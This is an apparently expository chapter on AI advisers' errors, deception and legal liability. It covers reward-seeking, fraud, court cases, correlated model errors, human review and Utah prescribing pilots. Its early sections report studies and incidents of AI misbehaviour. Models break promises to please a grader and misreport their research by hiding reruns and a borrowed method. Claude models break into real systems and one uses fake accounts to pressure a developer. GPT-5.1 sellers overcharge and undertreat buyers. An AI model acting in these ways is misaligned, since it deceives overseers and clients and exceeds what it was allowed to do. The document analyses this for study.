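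Training can produce a model that makes honest errors or one that says whatever it believes the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second kind of behaviour "reward-seeking", but they point out that a model can also earn high rewards without representing the grader at all. A false answer that survived training only because graders liked it therefore need not involve any aim to mislead them, just as a mechanic's honest mistake involves no aim to mislead the customer.

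The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs about the grader in two copies of the same model by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

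The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that had no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. This comes close to what the second mechanic did, because the model understood that it had made a promise and broke it when it believed that would be rewarded.

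The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may recognise that as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with users over the grader, but only because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. They also checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

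The results apply to coding tasks and models without safety training, so they do not show how often a released chatbot would tell a client what a grader would have liked. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They also warn that it may be hard to remove, because a model that seeks rewards competently can score as well in training as one that does what its developers intend.

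### Research reports that leave things out

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which models overstated their own work. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train language models, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

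Both models repeated almost identical training runs when they got stuck. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points better than a typical run. A researcher who reports only the best run can therefore make a useless method look like an improvement.

The models' records show that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods contributed little or drew on existing work.

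Owen and Bye say that the descriptions of the methods were not directly untrue, and they leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The models' working notes contradict the impression their reports gave, which is good evidence that the models did not believe it. The models also had something like a gain to make, since the task was to beat a score. The evidence that they aimed to mislead is weaker, because a model that wanted to deceive its readers would have done better to leave the fishing out of its notes too, unless it did not expect anyone to read them. It may also have learned from published papers that authors describe their methods proudly and don't mention failed runs.

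A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by building on the published human method, which was probably in its training data. It searched for the method's name in the code it was given but did not mention the method in its report. Colleagues would accuse a human researcher who did this of plagiarism, and few would accept incoherence as an excuse.

### Believing what suits the task

Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

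In these incidents, the humans made the false statement and the models kept relying on it for too long. The models resemble a mechanic whose client says the battery is new. She sees an old date stamped on it but decides the stamp must be wrong, because otherwise she would have to restart her diagnosis. She has not lied, but her mistake is not quite innocent, since she would probably have believed the stamp if it had helped her finish sooner.

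Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task among the causes of these incidents. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the company was most concerned about the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5. "Recklessness" is used here in its everyday sense, not its legal one.

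Motivated reasoning makes it hard to distinguish disbelief from error in people as well as in models. With a model, researchers could at least show a fresh copy the same evidence, give it no task to finish, and ask whether the system looked real. If the answer was yes, the first copy had probably ignored something it could recognise. If the answer was no, the problem would be poor judgement, and training the model to be more scrupulous might not prevent the next break-in.

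An incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute looks more like deception. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. A fake account is useful only if someone believes it is real, so using one is much stronger evidence of an aim to mislead than an overconfident answer or a flattering report.

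Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training improved them or because they were more aware of being tested.

### AI sellers that cheat

An AI adviser may cheat even though it has no use for money. Erlei and Meub tested how GPT-5.1 behaves as a seller in the standard market for credence goods. Each market had four AI sellers and four AI buyers. The sellers always knew what each buyer needed, so none of their wrong treatments could be an honest error.

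Some sellers had no stated goal. Others were told to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both. In one-round markets without safeguards, sellers with no stated goal always planned to give the minor treatment and charge for the major one. They never got to do this, because every buyer stayed away at the prices they asked.

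In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part. The table shows the results when buyers could neither check the treatment nor recognise a seller from one round to the next. The human figures come from Dulleck and colleagues' experiment.

| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Seller's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 73% | 79% | Not comparable |
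| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 62% | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | −0.82 |

A short instruction to consider the buyer largely stopped these two kinds of fraud, but it did not make the sellers fully honest. Those told to care about fairness often gave the major treatment to buyers with a minor problem. Erlei and Meub link this to sellers trying to even out incomes, since a buyer gains more from a successful minor treatment than from a major one.

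The sellers without a stated goal were not a neutral sample of the model's character, because Erlei and Meub had told every seller to act as a participant in an experiment, not to "break character", and to find a strategy and plan ahead. The instructions called the two sides Player A and Player B and did not mention patients or cars. GPT-5.1 may have treated the market as a game to win, much as many of the students did, and it might behave differently towards a real person with a broken car. The simulations cover only one model, but they show that a role and a score were enough to make it act as though it wanted money.

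AI buyers did little to discourage the fraud. They considered how low the prices were but ignored what they could infer from the markups about a seller's incentives. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had small and inconsistent effects.

### The model's aims and the firm's

The profit column in the table suggests why a firm might not add the instruction to be fair. In markets without reputation, when clients could check nothing, sellers with no stated goal earned about 2 per round and those told to be fair earned nothing. When clients could see which treatment they received, the fair sellers earned 0.85 per round, more than the 0.69 earned by sellers with no stated goal and the 0.54 earned by those told to maximise their own payoff.

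In Erlei's earlier experiments, human sellers could let an AI model set their prices and choose the treatments, and in some versions they could also choose its goal. They most often told it to maximize either the total payoff of both sides or their own payoff. When clients could see the goal, they went to sellers whose models were set to count the client's payoff, and the market became much more efficient. That improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. The model had the same abilities in every case, and whether it cheated depended on a goal that someone else chose and the client might not see.

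Suppose the garage from the earlier examples puts a chatbot at its front desk, and the chatbot recommends a new control unit to an owner whose car has only a loose plug.

| Reason for the recommendation | The chatbot | The garage |
|---|---|---|
| The garage told it to sell control units whatever the fault | Says what it does not believe | Commits the fraud |
| The garage gave it a false table of fault codes | Makes an honest error | Commits the fraud |
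| The developer trained it on ratings from people who liked confident answers | Makes an honest error, or says what it thinks raters like | Believes the advice |
| It misreads the code, and the garage notices rising sales but does not ask why | Makes an honest error | Profits from not checking |

An investigator could expose the instruction to sell control units by comparing the chatbot's advice with its answer to a neutral question, but this would not reveal the false table, because the chatbot would give the same wrong answer to anyone who asked. To find that fraud, the investigator would have to examine what the garage told the chatbot and what the garage knew.

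## Who is liable when an AI adviser is wrong

If a garage's chatbot misreads a fault code and nobody notices, the car owner cannot claim fraud. He has to show that somebody was careless or that the chatbot was a defective product.

In a more serious example, a patient takes warfarin, which thins the blood. His doctor asks an AI advice service whether he can also take fluconazole for a fungal infection, and it replies that the combination is safe. But fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect, and the patient is hospitalized with internal bleeding. The service belongs to a software firm, which built it on another company's language model, so the possible defendants are the doctor and the two companies. The doctor believed the answer, and neither company knew it was wrong.

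| Defendant | What the patient must prove to show negligence | Where the proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would have checked the answer, and checking would have prevented the bleeding | Competent doctors may reasonably rely on the service |
| Software firm | It owed him a duty of care, and reasonable testing would have exposed the fault | The firm tested the service well, and the error was rare |
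| Developer | A reasonable safeguard would have prevented this answer | He does not know how the company trained the model, and no safeguard prevents every error |

### When a professional may rely on AI

Whether the doctor was negligent depends partly on how reliable the service is. Suppose checking an answer takes $5 worth of time, and a wrong answer does $1,000 of harm on average. If one answer in 50 is wrong, checking prevents $20 of harm per answer, so skipping the check is negligent under the Hand formula. If one in 1,000 is wrong, checking prevents only $1 of harm per answer, and a reasonable doctor can skip it. A patient who gets the wrong answer then suffers just as much but has no claim against the doctor.

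Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, make a similar argument about people who publish a chatbot's false statements. They hold users responsible for checking what AI tells them, but accept that users may one day reasonably rely on models that rarely hallucinate. Better models could therefore mean that fewer clients are injured, but that a larger share of those injured have no claim against the professional, because relying on the model was reasonable.

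The warfarin patient has a stronger claim than most, because the interaction is well known and a competent doctor would probably have caught it.

### The firm that offers the advice

The best-known ruling on chatbot advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied, and learned that Air Canada did not accept such applications after travel.

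Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The airline replied that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

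Carelessness might have been the hardest part to prove. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt could hardly have found out how the airline tested it. The tribunal still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, because it could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website less than another. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not submit them. A firm that brought good test records or a clear disclaimer might have done better. A small claims decision also does not bind other courts.

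Moffatt was the airline's customer, had a screenshot of the chat, and could point to the correct rule on the same website. The warfarin patient never used the advice service and may not know that his doctor did.

### The developer of the model

To prove that a developer was careless, the patient would have to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently. One false answer is not enough, because every language model gives some. He might argue that the developer rewarded the model for guessing when it should have penalised wrong answers to medical questions. He would then have to show that this change would have prevented the false answer in his case.

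Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the statement, ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong, and Walters had not shown that he suffered a loss or that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The court reasoned that if merely operating a system that makes mistakes counted as negligence, the standard would in effect be strict liability.

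In Germany a claimant can get a court order against repeating a false statement without proving carelessness, but the order doesn't provide compensation. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a temporary order of this kind against xAI after its chatbot Grok claimed that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact.

### Judging AI without asking what it intended

Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could use AI to escape rules that depend on intent, since AI, in their view, has no intentions in the human sense. They compare an AI program to an agent who acts for someone else and creates risks without intending anything. They argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind the AI to objective standards of conduct. Using AI should not reduce the care anyone owes, so a firm whose AI does a trustee's job should owe the same high level of care as a human trustee.

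Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that a program, unlike a human speaker, has no freedom to protect. A human speaker's liability sometimes depends on what the speaker knew, because people who fear liability for innocent mistakes may keep quiet. A program's developer may still make it too cautious to be useful, though, and Ayres and Balkin recognise that the rules should not discourage useful innovation.

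One proposal compares a model that makes false statements to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model does not investigate its sources before it answers. Under this proposal, designers should choose training material carefully, filter and test the model's output, warn users, and fix new problems as they appear. A warning alone would not excuse poor design. Hosts and users would also have their own duties.

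Ayres and Balkin also suggest presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption handles honest error poorly because a developer can foresee that some answers will be false, so a court that applied it literally might treat every hallucination as a lie. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose weighing several factors to decide when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. A court could then distinguish a fake account that a model created to deceive someone from a birthday it got wrong.

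An objective standard still needs something to compare the AI's advice with. Suppose an AI adviser gives harmful wrong advice to 10 patients in 1,000, compared with 12 for rival systems and 20 for competent doctors. A doctor would have avoided six of the AI's ten errors, and a cheap safeguard that the developer left out would have prevented three.

| Rule | Patients the developer compensates |
|---|---|
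| Reasonable care in design | 3 |
| As good as rival systems or doctors on average | 0 |
| As good as a competent doctor in each case | 6 |
| Strict liability for wrong advice | 10 |

Comparing systems' average performance is simple where good test results exist, but it lets a developer that beats its rivals ignore a cheap safeguard. It also excuses errors that all the systems share, just as professional custom can excuse errors common among doctors. It is not always clear which system is better, since one may give both more right answers and more wrong ones than its rival.

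Comparing each answer with a competent doctor's would protect patients from mistakes no competent human would make. But the developer would pay for the six errors that the AI makes and doctors avoid, and get no credit for the 16 that doctors make and the AI avoids. That might discourage the developer from selling a system that halves the number of errors.

Under strict liability, the patient does not have to identify the missing safeguard, and the developer has a reason to look for new safeguards. However, the developer could also avoid payments by making the model decline questions it usually answers correctly.

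### The law in the European Union

The EU has adopted a limited form of strict liability in its revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for certain harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date.

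A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so a wrong answer is not automatically a defect. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, and the existence of a better product does not prove a defect. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. That will be hard to argue about hallucinations in general, since developers know about them.

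The patient must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes full proof too difficult, he only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and he does not have to explain how the model works. The software firm and the developer may both be liable, because a company that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover the doctor, because she provides a service.

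The directive also does not cover people who lose only money. It would not have helped Moffatt and will not help a car owner who pays for an unnecessary control unit. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money.

The directive also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes, and one reader suffered a skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive does not clearly settle whether the exclusion covers an AI model's answer. A developer could argue that the answer is information too, and the patient could reply that the defect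 lies in the software that produced it.

In a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, an American judge in May 2025 allowed product liability claims about defects in the chatbot app, but not about the ideas it expressed. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026.

Austria looks likely to miss the EU deadline. As of 4 December, its government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country adopts the directive into its own law, an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

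The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped people who lose only money. It was meant to make claims for carelessness easier, partly by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member thought the existing AI Act was enough. Claims for lost money still depend mainly on each country's law of contract and negligence.

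### Mistakes that somebody could check

A client cannot claim for an error that nobody notices. Some of the best-documented AI errors are invented references that professionals passed on. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving AI-invented material by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI. The count mainly covers cases where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, so it misses inventions that nobody caught.

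Courts can punish lawyers for failing to check AI-generated references, even if the lawyers believed the references were real. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). These penalties do not compensate the lawyer's client, who would have to sue for malpractice and show that the error caused a loss.

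The consulting firm Deloitte made a similar mistake in a review of the Australian system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. A welfare academic noticed that the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Crawford confirmed that neither work existed, and a journalist took the academic's concerns to the department. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

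Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format references, and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded that Deloitte return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587, arguing that the payment was for a report that met professional standards and that this one did not. The department did not have to prove negligence in court. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded the money, more than a fifth of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised for not following appropriate review and oversight procedures, but it had already insisted that its findings and recommendations stood.

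People could detect these errors because a public record contradicted them. Anyone can look up whether a book or a judgment exists, even if they cannot judge the advice built on it. Someone also had a reason to check. Opposing lawyers want to discredit a brief, the academic knew the field, and Moffatt had money at stake and could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's own page.

Invented references often go undetected where fewer people have a reason to check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

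Errors about what a real source means are harder to find than invented sources. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyer who had filed it removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. A search would confirm that the cases exist, so only someone who reads them would find the mistake. Deloitte's corrected footnotes similarly let the government check that the sources are real, but not whether the review reached the right conclusions.

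## What protects the client of an AI expert

Compensation comes only after somebody has noticed a mistake, when the patient on warfarin has already bled. Clients of an AI adviser can also get some protection before the advice does harm. They can ask another model, a doctor can review the answer, or the system can decline to give one. Each of these protects against only some errors.

### Asking a second model

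The patient's doctor could ask another company's model her question about fluconazole. She learns less from a matching answer if the two models often make the same mistakes, as with two mechanics who read the same fault code.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public ranking and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so models guessing at random would match a third of the time. The models actually matched 60 percent of the time. On the other ranking, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

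Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from a firm called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

These figures do not show how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measures this with an error correlation, which is 0 if the models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. When leading models from different companies judged which of two AI answers was better, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42. If n models have an average correlation of ρ, their combined opinion is worth roughly that of

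**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

independent models. For the whole group of six leading models, ρ was 0.44, so the six were worth 6/3.2, or about 1.9. Adding more models like these would never bring the total above 1/0.44, or 2.3.

The correlation varies a lot with the task. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 among three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent ones. On everyday calculations, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations between 0.38 and 0.65. These numbers also depend on the researchers' choices. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if all the models compared are similar, a blind spot they share looks like a hard question.

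*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on unusual cases from real patients. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, so a doctor who consulted all of them would have become more confident in a wrong reading. The systems would presumably fail this way less often on ordinary cases.

Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that a vote of twelve models got 88.0 percent of medical questions right, while the best single model got 88.3 percent at a tenth of the cost. The loss was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), where the best model answered 90.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and a vote of all fifteen only 84.3 percent, because weaker models outvoted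 better ones.

Agreement among models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues this, and found only four problems out of 198 on which a panel of four models was unanimous and clearly wrong. In one of them, all four models gave the energy per mole when the correct answer was per gram.

A client should therefore seek a second opinion from a model that makes different mistakes, and choosing a different maker is not a reliable way to find one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family of models shared just as many errors with the original judge. The checker whose errors differed most improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the one whose errors were most similar by 3, though the comparison covers only six set-ups. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of just 0.07 between leading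 models and weaker, freely available ones. But weaker models also make more mistakes, so adding them did not always improve the vote's accuracy. The doctor would probably do better to look up the two drugs in a database of interactions.

A second model is more useful against fraud. If the garage has told its chatbot to sell control units, or given it a false table of fault codes, the owner can describe the stalling to a model that has received neither.

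Companies also use one model to grade another before clients see it. Kim and colleagues found that a judging model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A company that tests its AI adviser this way may think the adviser is safer than it is.

### When the system declines to answer

An AI system that passes doubtful cases to a person protects the client without requiring a second opinion on every case. Utah has temporarily relaxed its rules to let the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions with AI. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians thought 31 percent of those referrals were overcautious, so about nine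 in every hundred patients waited for a doctor they did not need. That seems acceptable in a new system.

This works only if the AI is less sure when it is wrong. The safeguard tested on SimpleQA looked for doubt by comparing two answers from the same model. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight answers to each medical question. In three sets of questions, more than half got the same answer all eight times, and between 13 and 22 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79 percent were. (Some of the models were small, and the best current ones may do better.)

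Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it documents that contradicted its answer changed 14 to 27 percent of the wrong answers and 3 to 6 percent of the right ones. If 180 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, and the documents changed 20 percent of the wrong answers and 4 percent of the right ones, the model would change 36 wrong answers and 33 right ones. Accepting every new answer would gain almost nothing, but a doctor who reviewed those 69 cases would find that the original answer was wrong in about half of them. This review would miss the other 144 wrong answers.

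A client who cannot check an AI expert's answer also cannot judge it by how hesitant it sounds. Manrique and colleagues scored AI models' written legal answers for how well they addressed the question and for whether they were correct, and answers that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were the right ones. The models had to work from memory, and a search tool would probably have helped. But high stated confidence is useful only if somebody has checked the system's calibration on similar questions.

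### Doctors who see wrong advice

Many companies and regulators rely on a human to review the AI's recommendations. The reviewer has to recognise a wrong answer, but people tend to follow a machine's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of sudden breathing failure, some of which came with an AI's prediction.

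| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73% |
| Ordinary AI | 76% |
| Ordinary AI, with an explanation | 77% |
| Deliberately biased AI | 62% |
| Deliberately biased AI, with an explanation | 64% |

One of the biased systems tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the AI had relied on. With the biased systems, these parts had nothing to do with the illness, which should have warned the clinicians. But the two points they gained from the explanations could be due to chance.

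Training in the use of AI does not reliably stop people from following its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

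Experience helps somewhat in resisting an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that were sometimes wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so even they followed many wrong suggestions.

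Trusting a system that is usually right is not obviously foolish, and these researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a doctor in an experiment knows that someone will look at her answers. A busy doctor who has already approved two hundred correct prescriptions that day has less reason to look closely at the next one.

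### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Even a careful reviewer may do harm if the AI is better at the job. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system's several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares MAI-DxO with general physicians.

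| Cases | MAI-DxO | General physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Suppose a doctor reviews the AI's answers to a hundred of the very hard cases, of which 83 are right and 17 are wrong. She helps patients when she corrects a wrong answer and harms them when she overrules a right one. If she corrects five wrong answers and overrules eight right ones, her review leaves the patients worse off overall. To break even, she must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. If the AI were right only half the time, she would do more good than harm by being even slightly more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overrule a right one. The more accurate the AI is, the better a reviewer has to be at telling when it is wrong, and the fewer wrong answers she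 sees to learn from.

Accuracy would fall to her own 36 percent if she always insisted on her own diagnosis, and stay at 83 percent if she always deferred. In the second case, her signature would add only a person who could be sued.

The comparison disadvantaged the doctors, who worked alone with reference materials. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft says its artificial intelligence outperforms doctors' diagnoses in complex cases*, notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and the study did not include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

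A reviewer who is worse at diagnosis than the AI can still be useful if she has information the AI lacks. She can see that the patient is sweating, or find out that the record belongs to another patient. She can also refuse a treatment that would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong. Giving her those tasks makes more sense than asking whether she agrees with the AI's diagnosis.

### An AI that checks the doctor

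The doctor can also decide first and have the AI look for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this arrangement covering 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The researchers randomly gave some clinicians AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model. It read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician made the final decision.

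Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also made about a third fewer errors in taking the patient's history, so the tool probably reduced shirking as well as mistakes. A clinician who has not asked how long a child has had a fever can still ask if a warning appears during the visit.

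Unlike the unsuccessful program in the Swiss emergency departments, AI Consult responded to what the clinician had written and interrupted her only when something looked wrong. Penda also coached its staff to act on the warnings.

The study has weaknesses. The physicians judged errors from the notes, so better notes could account for some of the improvement. OpenAI took part in the research. The share of patients who later said they felt no better was 3.8 percent with the tool and 4.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

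The tool cannot help when the clinician and the model make the same mistake, because the light stays green. The clinician may then become more confident, as the Berlin students did when their checklist left out the right diagnosis. The model also cannot detect when she records an examination she never made.

### Loosening supervision in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes creams for it without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the supervision loosens as evidence accumulates.

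| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | Review the prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| After that | Review a sample every week |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a stricter version of the general rules for such pilots. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. To move past this stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a case it should have refused. In the long run, physicians check at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month.

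Some of the protections work without anyone reviewing the AI's judgement. The AI can choose only from approved creams, and fixed rules stop it from treating minors, pregnant patients or severe acne. These rules apply however confident the model is. But they cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, and they will not stop the AI from treating a patient who does not know she is pregnant. After a serious injury or system failure, the company must return to having physicians check every prescription. Utah also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human, which removes one incentive to shirk.

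How much would the weekly samples reveal? Suppose 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong. A random sample of n prescriptions will contain n/100 errors on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

**1 − 0.99ⁿ.**

If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors she sees, 0.995 replaces 0.99.

| Prescriptions checked | Errors in the sample, on average | Chance of finding at least one | Chance if the reviewer recognises half |
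|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | 5 | 99% | 92% |

A reviewer who reads 20 prescriptions a week will usually find no errors, which is only weak evidence that the system is reliable. Even a hundred correct prescriptions in a row would not rule out an error rate of 3 percent, since a system with that rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty.

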